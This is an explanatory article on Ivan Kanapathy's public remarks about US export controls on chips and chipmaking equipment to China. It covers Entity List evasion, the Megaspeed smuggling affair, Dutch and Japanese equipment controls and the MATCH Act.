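# Ivan Kanapathy on US Export Controls on Chips and Chipmaking Equipment to China

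## Who Ivan Kanapathy is and what the chip controls do

Ivan Kanapathy is a retired US Marine Corps officer. Since January 2025 he has been senior director for Asia at the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy. US export controls on chips determine which advanced semiconductors and chipmaking machines companies may sell to China. The US government has tightened these controls in stages since 2018. Kanapathy worked on China policy in the White House for the first three years of that period, left for a consultancy, and later returned. All of his known public remarks on chips date from the years between his two periods in the White House.

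Kanapathy was a military attaché from 2014 to 2017 at the American Institute in Taiwan, which does the work of a US embassy there. He served on the National Security Council staff from March 2018 to July 2021, as director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia and as deputy senior director for Asian affairs. Beacon Global Strategies' company profile, *Ivan Kanapathy Joined BGS in November 2021*, lists technology and investment among the matters he handled, along with diplomatic, military and cyber policy.

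The chip controls took shape during those years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, the first Trump administration blacklisted the telecoms company Huawei and several Chinese chip firms, and in 2020 it extended US rules to foreign factories that made Huawei's chips. It is hard to say how much of this was Kanapathy's doing. A speaker biography, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Ivan Kanapathy*, credits him with "shepherding" the largest shift in US policy toward China in four decades, but this language is promotional and doesn't connect him with any particular rule.

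In November 2021 Kanapathy joined Beacon Global Strategies, which advises companies on geopolitical risk, national security and defence. He worked in its Indo-Pacific practice and ran its Taiwan Analysis Center, according to the firm's announcement of his return to government (Beacon Global Strategies, 2025). He also taught at Georgetown University as an adjunct and held non-resident posts at two Washington think tanks, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments.

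The Beacon job matters in weighing his views because companies that pay for advice on Asian security may gain or lose a lot from export rules. Beacon's notices don't name any clients or link his opinions on chips to anyone's business. But when he testified to Congress's U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in June 2023, the commission's accompanying biography, *Ivan Kanapathy*, listed Georgetown and the two think tanks and omitted Beacon, which he had joined nineteen months earlier.

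Kanapathy appears still to hold the White House post, as there is no public report of him leaving, though the National Security Council has been losing staff. In June 2026, Reuters reported the departures of the senior director for Europe and a deputy national security adviser in *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up* (2026). Two months later, Slattery (2026) reported in *White House national security official to depart administration* that a second deputy, Andy Baker, would also leave, and called this the latest change in a months-long shake-up.

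Kanapathy's post may give him less influence than it once would have. Reuters found that most of the Council's staff have had no part in key decisions since Marco Rubio became national security adviser in 2025 while still running the State Department. The 2026 reshuffle might restore some of the Council's influence. So it would be a mistake to assume that the administration's chip decisions are Kanapathy's own, or that he opposes those that fit poorly with his earlier statements.

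### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. It keeps a list of "dual-use" items, which have both commercial and military uses. For many of them, an exporter needs a licence, which is BIS's permission to send a specific item to a specific customer.

When an export requires a licence, BIS can approve the application, deny it, or approve it with conditions. For some destinations, it announces in advance that it will lean towards approval or denial (a "presumption of approval" or a "presumption of denial"). Two administrations can therefore apply much the same rule with very different results for trade. Results can also change within one administration. In the spring of 2025, BIS told the chip designer Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, and in August it approved the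 sales.

BIS can base a licence requirement on the buyer or on the product. The Entity List covers buyers. It names foreign organisations that BIS considers involved, or at risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, and anyone shipping controlled goods to them needs a licence. The list does not restrict sales to companies that are not on it. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of ChangXin Memory Technologies, a leading Chinese maker of memory chips. It was not on the list as of September 2025, so the list did not stop it from buying American chipmaking equipment.

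Under a country-wide control, exporters need a licence to send China any chip or machine that exceeds a technical threshold, whoever the buyer is. This helps exporters because they don't have to work out who is behind a company name. But somebody has to choose the threshold, and a manufacturer can design a product to fall just below it.

The rules of October 2022 barred Nvidia's H100 chip from China, and the company quickly produced a slightly weaker version, the H800, that was legal to export. BIS did not restrict the H800 until October 2023, and Chinese buyers stocked up in the meantime. Gregory Allen of CSIS cited this to a House panel in April 2025 as a case of the government failing to foresee an obvious response, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025).

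In their simple form, both of these tools apply to goods leaving the United States, but most of the world's advanced chips never pass through the country. The foreign direct product rule can extend US controls to chips made abroad with American technology. Suppose a factory in Taiwan uses American machines or software to make a processor for Huawei, and plans to ship it directly to China. Neither the factory nor the customer is American, but under the rule the chip counts as a product of American technology. The factory therefore needs a licence from BIS before shipping it, much as if the chip were leaving from California.

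BIS widened the rule in 2020 to cover chips made for Huawei in this way. In *Europe-China Relations and Transatlantic Cooperation*, his statement to the commission, Kanapathy (2023) described the result as a control that "restricts companies worldwide if they use certain U.S. technology in their processes." Such controls are usually called extraterritorial. A factory that did without the American technology would fall outside the rule, so the control is only as strong as the American position in the tools and software that chipmakers can't easily replace.

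### The October 2022 rules and their revisions

On 7 October 2022, BIS moved from blacklisting particular Chinese firms toward restricting China's access to whole classes of technology. The new rules covered advanced computing and AI chips and the inputs to supercomputers. They also covered equipment for making advanced logic chips, which do calculations, and advanced memory chips, which store data.

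The equipment controls extended earlier practice. In 2019 and 2020 Washington had worked privately with the Dutch and Japanese governments to keep the most advanced machines out of China. The 2022 rules, in Kanapathy's account, widened the thresholds for logic chipmaking and added comparable ones for memory and storage. The controls on AI chips and supercomputer inputs were extraterritorial, so that foreign factories could not supply them instead. BIS applied the same extraterritorial controls to certain named organisations that it linked to advanced computing for military use.

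The US government gave both military and industrial reasons for the controls. China has a policy of military-civil fusion, which means moving technology between its civilian and military sectors, and US officials argued that a chip sold to a Chinese company for commercial purposes could be used for weapons development or intelligence. In 2014, Beijing set a goal of building a world-leading semiconductor industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030, and the controls were also meant to slow that effort and preserve the American lead.

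These reasons overlap but can lead to different policies. An official who cares only about weapons might allow ordinary commercial sales if they could be confident about the end user, while one who wants to hold back the whole industry would still block them.

American companies had been helping to build that industry. According to the Congressional Research Service, US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion by 2024. These figures exclude US sales that reach China through third countries, so they understate the trade and may overstate the fall. The sales brought American firms revenue and also helped China develop some competitive capabilities.

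Critics say the controls cost US companies revenue and push Chinese customers to develop substitutes, when it would be better to keep those customers dependent on American suppliers. Supporters usually reply that Beijing was already committed to self-reliance and shuts foreign firms out as its own become capable, so selling more would mostly help China fill its gaps sooner.

BIS has revised the rules repeatedly. The main changes up to September 2025 were these:

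- October 2023: BIS closed the gap that had let the H800 through, by counting a chip's total processing performance and its performance density (roughly, computing power relative to size). It also brought in Chinese chip designers that use American design software.
- December 2024: BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to more equipment and chips, put China-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need, and added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List.
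- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme meant to keep China from getting computing power through third countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind it.
- March and September 2025: BIS added 42 and then 23 more Chinese organisations to the Entity List.
- May to July 2025: BIS required licences for sales of chip-design software to China, then dropped the requirement after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US firms.
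- August 2025: BIS approved sales of Nvidia's H20 and a comparable chip from its rival AMD, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.
- September 2025: BIS withdrew a standing authorisation that had spared the Chinese plants of the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix from needing individual licences, with effect from the end of the year.

Up to January 2025, almost all the changes tightened the controls, though they often came late. Allen gave the House panel another example of delay, the restriction on high-bandwidth memory. The government signalled it in July 2024 and imposed it in December, and Allen said Huawei used those months to build a stockpile that would last several years.

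After January 2025, the administration tightened some controls and loosened others, and it gave up a control on design software in exchange for a Chinese concession on trade. Some former officials have objected to that exchange because earlier administrations had refused Beijing's attempts to bargain over national security controls. Kanapathy was in office throughout this period, but no public source shows what he advised.

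### What he has said in public

His record on chips consists only of one magazine article, a few comments to reporters, and a few paragraphs in longer testimony.

*U.S. Peppers China With New Restrictions* (Sayers and Kanapathy 2022) appeared in *Foreign Policy* in February 2022, nearly eight months before the October rules. Eric Sayers, the co-author, was a managing director at Beacon by the time Kanapathy left the firm. According to the article's one-line published summary, a slew of new measures was fundamentally changing economic relations. The article is evidence of Kanapathy's early interest in the restrictions, but not of what he thought of the October rules.

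Within a week of those rules, he told the *New York Times* that Chinese companies could easily get around the Entity List. He told the paper much the same in February 2023, in connection with sanctions on Russia.

Kanapathy's fullest statement is his testimony of 15 June 2023 to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it on the security side of economic relations with China. It was his first appearance before the commission, and the hearing was about Europe. The agenda lists him on an afternoon panel on strategic issues with specialists from the European Council on Foreign Relations and the International Institute for Strategic Studies (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2023).

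His written statement covers European views of China, then trade and investment restrictions, then Taiwan. He raises chip controls in the second part, when discussing allies that lag behind Washington and how the US government grants licences. He began by telling the commissioners that his views were his own and not those of his past or present employers. He was then a private citizen, commenting on the policy of an administration he no longer worked for.

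Chips come up again in the part on Taiwan. Kanapathy wrote that a conflict over the island would push the world economy into depression, because electronics supply chains everywhere depend on it. He also defended Germany's offer to subsidize a plant there by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. He argued that TSMC's foreign plants can't run without a constant flow of people, supplies and information from Taiwan, so each new one gives another country a stake in keeping the peace. He rejected the claim in Chinese propaganda that such projects hollow out Taiwan's industry. His argument is about deterrence and doesn't directly address what the United States should let China buy.

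The last item is a comment to Reuters in October 2023, in which he criticized the Biden administration for reopening high-level economic talks with Beijing. There are no known interviews, speeches or articles by him on chip controls since he returned to the White House in January 2025.

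## Why he says blacklisted companies can evade controls

Kanapathy made two short remarks about companies evading restrictions that target them by name. The first appeared on 13 October 2022 in *With New Crackdown, Biden Wages Global Campaign on Chinese Technology*, a *New York Times* article by Ana Swanson and Edward Wong. Kanapathy, who had worked in the Trump White House, said that companies could evade that administration's Entity List restrictions relatively easily because each listing applied to only one company name and address.

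Swanson cited him again on 22 February 2023 in *China's Economic Support for Russia Could Elicit More Sanctions*, which covered US sanctions on Russia and China's growing support for the Russian economy. Kanapathy said it was "quite easy" to get around export controls with front companies or by changing names and addresses, and added that "China is quite adept at that." He was talking about evasion in general, not about how AI chips such as Nvidia's reach China.

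"One name and one address" is a slight simplification, because one entry on the Bureau of Industry and Security's list can carry several addresses. Under the guidance in the bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2025), a customer at the same address as a listed company is a red flag that the exporter has to look into before shipping. But this only helps if the new company keeps something of the old one, such as its address.

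### An invented example

Suppose BIS has put Company A, a Chinese server maker, on the Entity List. A's managers register Company B in another Chinese city, and B orders the chip that A can't get. The seller's compliance staff check B's name and address against the list and find no match. The Entity List restrictions don't prevent them from shipping the chip unless they know or suspect that it is for A.

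A country-wide control removes this problem, because the seller would need a licence to send the chip to B, whatever name B uses. So the October 2022 rules had already dealt with much of the weakness Kanapathy described that week, at least for the most advanced chips. For a chip below the control's technical threshold, the seller still has to check names.

Now suppose a BIS rule treats any company at least half owned by a listed company as listed too. If A, a listed company, owns 60% of B, the seller needs a licence to supply B. If A cuts its stake to 49% and no other listed company holds shares, the rule no longer covers B, even though A's managers may still run it. The seller also has to find out who owns B, which is harder than searching a list of names.

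Finally, B could move to Singapore, where a control on shipments to China doesn't by itself apply. Since October 2023, BIS has also required a licence for advanced AI chips going to companies headquartered in China, or with a parent there, wherever they operate. A seller who traces B back to A therefore has to apply for one. If the ownership papers go back only as far as a Singaporean company, the seller may see no reason to apply. The ownership rule has the same cut-off abroad as in China, so it covers B if A owns 60% of it but not if A owns 49%.

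### Errors, staffing and the 50% rule

A 2025 Reuters investigation found that the list's Chinese entries were full of errors and outdated details, according to The Standard's *US blacklist on China is riddled with errors outdated details*. Five former US officials acknowledged that BIS had trouble updating entries and sorting out possible cases of mistaken identity, partly because it lacked staff. One called the agency "woefully under-resourced." Outdated entries make evasion even easier, because a listed company that has moved may no longer match its entry.

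Matthew Borman, a senior BIS official until March 2025, gave Reuters almost the same account as Kanapathy, saying that many listed entities are front companies and that "they can move to a different address with a different name." Borman had overseen the controls, so his account is good support for Kanapathy's claim. More staff would help BIS keep up, but BIS would still be adding companies to the list after they had started buying.

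BIS has tried to prevent this by listing some addresses themselves. In 2024 it listed sixteen in Hong Kong and Turkey. More than 1,400 entities were based there, according to figures from the analytics firm Kharon cited by the Wisconsin Project, a research group on arms proliferation. An exporter who gets an order from a new company at one of these addresses now has a warning. The policy was aimed at Russian and Iranian procurement networks, so it fits the setting of Kanapathy's second remark better than the chip trade. A network can also move to another address, but it needs a landlord or registration agent willing to take the risk.

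In September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, often called the 50% rule, which extended the licence requirement to companies at least half owned by certain listed ones. BIS suspended the rule for a year that November, after about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension through 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connected the extension to the truce between the two governments. So as of December 2026, a listed company's subsidiary does not need its own licence under the Entity List unless BIS has listed it too.

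Kanapathy's reasoning seems to support the 50% rule, which is based on a company's ownership rather than its name, but he has made no known public comment on the rule.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, began as a spinoff of a Chinese gaming business. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025 (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). US officials suspect that some of the chips ended up in China.

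In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, described how Megaspeed got its chips. About three weeks after BIS extended the AI chip controls to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide, Megaspeed's ownership passed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, to a newly incorporated Singaporean one. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from the Chinese technology group Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on chips. Suppliers shipped the chips without a licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

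Megaspeed put servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Much of this may have been legal, because the rules generally allowed it as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. A Chinese company could therefore train models on chips it wasn't allowed to buy, without anyone having to smuggle them.

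The smuggling allegation rests largely on about 50,000 chips. Grunewald says Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, but couldn't find the other 50,000 or so. Stanciuc (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, instead describes the 50,000 as a shortfall in the count of partner sales that Nvidia gave US officials. Either version is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that the chips crossed a border.

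Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but gave no number. It told Washington it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they held no Megaspeed hardware. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. The Department of Justice (2026) is leading a criminal investigation of the company, but its joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November announced no charges. On 3 December a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

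Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June 2025. According to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed still imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, that November. McGuire says Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Inspur is on the Entity List, but suppliers can sell AI chips to Aivres without a licence because the controls don't cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

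Kanapathy's point about names and addresses explains part of this. Aivres does business under a different name from its listed affiliate, and a change of owner on paper let Megaspeed pass as Singaporean. The ownership change got around a country-wide control rather than the Entity List, which suggests that the weakness he described affects any rule that depends on who the buyer is on paper, including the rules meant to improve on the list.

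His point doesn't explain why Megaspeed was missing from the list. Commerce officials had been investigating the company since 2024 and knew its name and address. It also doesn't account for the rentals, which needed no disguise, or for resale further down the supply chain, where the first buyer may be a genuine computer manufacturer.

Some of the other smuggling cases fit his description better. OBON, a Bangkok firm, reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers in a case that led to charges against a co-founder of the American manufacturer Super Micro. Those servers would need over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. In most of the alleged cases, Grunewald writes, a little-known company orders and receives far more chips than it has a clear use for. Sellers who only check names would miss such orders, though they might catch them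 by asking what the chips are for.

There is also evidence that listed buyers still get chips themselves. In *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, Yang (2026) reported purchases by institutions that were already on the blacklist.

### Washington's response

BIS was slow to act against Megaspeed publicly. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June its agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, but it did not list the company. Nvidia has emphasised this, telling the *Financial Times* that it blocked Megaspeed voluntarily, without a listing or an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a supplier that it needs a licence for a particular customer. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, observes that this helps Jensen Huang's defence and makes things harder for the Commerce Secretary,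 Howard Lutnick.

The affair became a political crisis in November 2026, when Jensen Huang admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of spying for China. (They are not related, and China denies the espionage claims.) He resigned as Nvidia's chief executive and returned within two weeks, after President Trump intervened with the company's board. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for not listing Megaspeed, saying other departments had pushed for it. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), Trump defended Lutnick as careful not to upset China. If that is right, the delay was at least partly a diplomatic choice that better screening would not have prevented.

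Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exception for qualifying buyers with US headquarters (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres also need a licence if they use such chips to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. In the example above, the seller would now need a licence to ship to Company B in Singapore even if Company B's ownership papers looked entirely local.

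The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, but doesn't name Kanapathy.

On 23 November BIS finally put Megaspeed on the Entity List (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). It also added six other entities in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, including Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. With the 50% rule suspended, BIS had to name the subsidiary to be sure of covering it.

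McGuire questioned whether the listing would stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips, because it left out the usual footnote extending the ban to foreign-made goods. BIS disagreed, saying its existing rules for advanced computing already covered those goods. The dispute probably matters less than it would have a year earlier, because advanced chips going to Singapore or Malaysia now need a licence anyway.

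Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said the controls would be "tightened up" if the government confirmed that the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026).

Jensen Huang had long said there was no evidence of smuggling, but at the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December he conceded that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said this happened after manufacturers had built Nvidia's chips into their own systems, and said of the buyers of those systems that "they're not my customers." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and had never sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them. He said Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including affiliates it had only learned about from recent reporting. The number of chips that reached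 China remains unknown. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### Whether the list still slows buyers down

Someone could accept everything Kanapathy said and still defend the Entity List. A listed company has to find or create another buyer, pay middlemen and perhaps do without the manufacturer's support. That takes time and money, and in AI even a few months' delay may be worth having. The people involved also risk prison. The Justice Department says seventeen defendants have been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration. In a case announced in October, prosecutors accuse the owner of a technology company of sending restricted servers to China (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). These are charges, not convictions, and the sums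 involved suggest that a lot of hardware got through before anyone was caught.

The delay the list causes is hard to estimate, but Megaspeed's case suggests what an earlier listing could have done. Nvidia's block in June 2025 applied only to Nvidia's own sales. If BIS had listed Megaspeed that month, other suppliers would have needed a licence too, and the November shipment to Malaysia would have been much riskier for whoever sold it. On Kanapathy's reasoning, the people behind Megaspeed could have started over under another name, but they would have had to win Nvidia's certification, Alibaba's business and billions of dollars in financing again.

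## Chipmaking equipment, the Netherlands and Japan

Keeping Nvidia's chips out of China achieves less if Chinese factories can make good chips themselves. To do that, they need imported machines, most of which come from five companies: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. They hold 80 to 85% of the world market, McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation*. Kanapathy's longest argument about chips, in his June 2023 testimony, is about what the US government should do when other governments regulate some of the major suppliers.

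The difficulty is greatest in lithography, the step that prints a circuit pattern onto silicon with light. Only ASML makes EUV machines. Dutch and Japanese companies make DUV machines, an older type that still prints most layers of every modern chip. No American company sells either machine for advanced chips, so Washington can't keep them out of China just by restricting its own exporters.

Washington first handled exports of chipmaking equipment to China through private talks with the Dutch and Japanese in 2019 and 2020. Kanapathy described these talks to the commission but did not claim any part in them. According to McGuire, the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch in 2019 not to export EUV machines to anyone in China.

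In October 2022, the US extended its export controls to more kinds of chipmaking machines, and its allies had to decide whether to do the same. Kanapathy told the commission that, as of June 2023, Japan had recently matched the US controls and the Netherlands would soon do so. German companies also make tools that advanced chipmaking depends on, particularly in optics, but Germany had given no sign that it would control their export.

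### Why he wanted Washington to move first

A group of states coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but Kanapathy thought it useless against a strategic competitor. Its decisions aren't binding, and its practical purpose is to keep dangerous goods from rogue states and terrorists. It also requires consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block any proposal aimed at China.

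Kanapathy concluded that any future EU export control regime would probably be "non-binding, toothless, or both." The European Commission had often spoken in favour of EU-level controls to counter military-civil fusion, but had not produced any restrictions. In May 2023 it suggested limiting trade with countries, including China, that helped Russia get around Western export controls. Germany and Italy objected at once, and the proposal shrank.

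American companies often complain that if export controls stop them from shipping a technology to China, foreign competitors get the market to themselves, and multinationals have a reason to move research and production to places that US rules don't reach. Over time, this could weaken the American industry that the controls are supposed to protect. Kanapathy called the concern justified as long as Europe stayed relatively passive. He thought Japan and Britain could benefit too, but that Europe was most likely to exploit the opening because it shared the fewest of Washington's worries about China.

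Kanapathy concluded that because European governments would keep lagging, Washington should "not hesitate to employ unilateral and extraterritorial economic tools when necessary," though an industry lobbyist could use the same premises to argue for weaker controls. He also thought that the United States set an example by moving first, and that Europe was following it months or years later and less thoroughly.

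These two pieces of advice partly conflict. Setting an example works only if allies choose to follow it, whereas an extraterritorial rule binds their companies whether or not the allies agree. Kanapathy's phrase "when necessary" allows for both, but he didn't say how long Washington should wait for an ally before acting alone. He also didn't call for rules binding ASML or Tokyo Electron. The extraterritorial controls he described in the testimony covered advanced computing, not chipmaking equipment.

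### A $100 million order

Suppose a Chinese chip factory wants $100 million of etching machines, which carve patterns into silicon, and an American company and a Japanese one both make suitable models. If Washington bars only the American company from selling them, the factory buys from the Japanese one. China still gets its machines, perhaps a few months late because engineers have to adapt the production line. The American company loses $100 million in sales to its rival and has a reason to build its next machines in a country where the rule doesn't apply.

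If Japan adopts the same rule, neither company can sell, and the factory has to use Chinese machines or shelve its plans. The American company still loses $100 million, but its rival gains nothing. Japan gives up a sale it could have had by doing nothing, which is a good reason for an ally to delay or to match only part of the rule.

With the foreign direct product rule, Washington can block the sale without Tokyo's agreement. The Japanese machine contains chips made with American equipment, so the seller needs a licence from BIS, and BIS refuses. The factory doesn't get the machine, just as if Japan had matched the rule. But the Japanese company has to obey a restriction its government didn't choose, and BIS has to detect violations in a country whose officials may not want to help.

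### Replies at the hearing

In his spoken statement, Kanapathy repeated the points about offshoring and unilateral action but left out the history of Dutch, Japanese and German equipment. No commissioner asked him about that history. The discussion was mostly about whether the United States could rely on Europe at all.

Janka Oertel of the European Council on Foreign Relations was more hopeful than Kanapathy. In *Europe-China relations on strategic issues and transatlantic cooperation*, Oertel (2023) wrote that people tend to underestimate how much collective action European governments can take when their interests are deeply affected. As evidence, she cited EU members' agreement on sanctions against Russia despite their earlier divisions. She was discussing a possible conflict over Taiwan, so her point doesn't directly answer Kanapathy's on chipmaking tools.

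Her writing on chip controls gives him some support. Many European observers saw the American rules as an attempt to "keep China down," and few presented them as necessary for national security. She also pointed out that the Dutch were exposing themselves to Chinese retaliation by cooperating, so allies may risk more than lost sales when they adopt controls.

Veerle Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies said the October 2022 controls had confirmed to some Europeans that the United States was still pursuing "at heart an America First policy." She wrote that the breadth of the rules might have surprised even the Dutch, although the two governments had apparently since settled their disagreement. She wanted longer and franker discussions before Washington acted, and thought American officials had failed to explain that the controls would hurt their own companies first.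 This affects enforcement as well as goodwill, because a government that sees a control as commercial favouritism has little reason to enforce it.

Kanapathy conceded that it was "probably true to some extent" that the United States pursued its China policies without properly consulting Europeans. But he said this complaint didn't carry much weight in Washington while the United States was giving Ukraine more aid than all of Europe combined. He also told the commissioners that the United States competes commercially with France and Germany in many ways, and that they often see America as a competitor too.

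Kanapathy thought Germans understood that they had to reduce their dependence on China, but that the economic damage from the break with Russia had given them a reason to put it off. When a commissioner asked why he didn't think Europe was acting, he cited new German investment in China and the large amount of Huawei equipment in Germany's 5G network. He said holding discussions was very different from "taking the hard actions." Oertel agreed that the Huawei equipment was a real problem and put its share at 65%, but she replied that America's trade with China had also grown the year before, and that many smaller German firms were halting investment there or pulling out.

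### What the allies did next

Kanapathy was right about Japan and the Netherlands. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect on 23 July 2023. The Dutch rules followed on 1 September and required licences for the more advanced DUV machines and some tools that deposit thin films on silicon. Both countries had acted within eleven months of the American rules, a fairly short delay for controls that cost their companies business. In September 2024 the Dutch government added two older DUV models.

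Germany did less, introducing national licence requirements for some quantum and chipmaking items in July 2024. The Dutch rules may matter more for German optics, because Zeiss, the best-known supplier, makes lenses and mirrors that reach China inside ASML's machines. In November 2025, the EU added some chipmaking equipment to its common list of dual-use goods. That list is binding, which counts against Kanapathy's forecast, though each member state still decides on its own licences.

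Kanapathy overstated the case when he said Japan had "matched" the American controls. According to McGuire, by November 2025 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with Washington on which tools to keep out of China as a whole, but their rules were looser for the factories that make China's most advanced chips. American companies couldn't sell those factories any tools, while Dutch and Japanese companies only had to withhold certain advanced ones.

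Servicing was another gap. Lithography machines need constant maintenance, and US rules had led American companies to stop all servicing at advanced Chinese factories, both on site and remotely. Allied companies still had staff at advanced factories, including those of Huawei and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. McGuire thought China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help. If so, a servicing ban could reduce what China makes with machines it already owns, which limits on new sales can't do.

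Chinese toolmakers could also still buy most parts from Japan and other US allies. Washington had put most of these toolmakers on the Entity List. But engineers often design chipmaking tools to accept parts from several suppliers, so a Japanese pump or power unit could replace an American one.

American policy had gaps too. Both the US and the allied rules let China keep buying certain DUV machines. In 2024, China bought 90 of ASML's immersion machines, the more capable kind of DUV, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Those 90 made up 70% of ASML's worldwide sales of immersion machines. Between 2022 and 2024, five Chinese factories under comprehensive US controls were among the top thirty customers of every major toolmaker, including the American ones.

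### Did the business go abroad?

There is good evidence that foreign rivals took some of the business, as Kanapathy had warned. McGuire cites a congressional investigation of Chinese customers that American companies could no longer supply. Between 2022 and 2024, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from these customers more than tripled, while their total revenue from China grew by only half.

But the three largest American companies still sold more than $20 billion worth of tools in China in 2024, compared with about $17 billion for ASML and Tokyo Electron together. The Congressional Research Service counted only $4.2 billion in direct US exports that year, which suggests that much of what the American companies sell in China ships from other countries. This is consistent with Kanapathy's worry about offshoring, but it doesn't show that the controls caused it, since companies also build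 plants abroad to cut costs or to be near customers.

The rules did reward production abroad in at least one respect. Foreign subsidiaries of American and allied companies could sell some equipment to blacklisted Chinese factories without a licence, even when their parent companies could not. The Biden administration closed this route in December 2024 with the foreign direct product rule. The rule applied to any foreign tool that contained American content or a chip made with American equipment, which in practice means every tool. Over the next three months, American toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted factories.

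But the administration exempted tools from 33 allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, because it was still trying to persuade them to tighten their own rules. In the invented example, an American company could no longer fill the order from a plant in Malaysia, but its Japanese rival could still fill it from Japan. Washington had adopted extraterritorial controls, as Kanapathy advised, but had spared the competitors he was worried about. The exemptions were still in place when McGuire testified in November 2025, ten months after Kanapathy returned to the White House.

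McGuire wanted Washington to suspend the exemptions and restore them for each country that fully matched the American controls. He had helped develop the controls in government, so he is an advocate as well as a witness. His own evidence also shows that persuasion can work. He reported that China still couldn't make chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation at scale, and he gave its lack of EUV machines as a major reason. Washington had secured the restriction on exporting those machines to China by negotiating with the Dutch. The threat of harsher measures may have helped, since ASML's machines depend on parts that only American companies make.

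### The MATCH Act

Congress may now end the exemptions itself. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to their equipment, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The bill would also cover more DUV machines. It gained support after the reports about Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, although those concerned finished chips, not chipmaking equipment. The deadline would settle how long to wait for an ally, which Kanapathy left open. He has made no known public comment on the bill.

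The Dutch government strongly opposes the MATCH Act. The foreign ministry says each country should set its own export rules and calls extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners." Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all, as Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. On 2 December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" beside the French president in Paris. Two days later he announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

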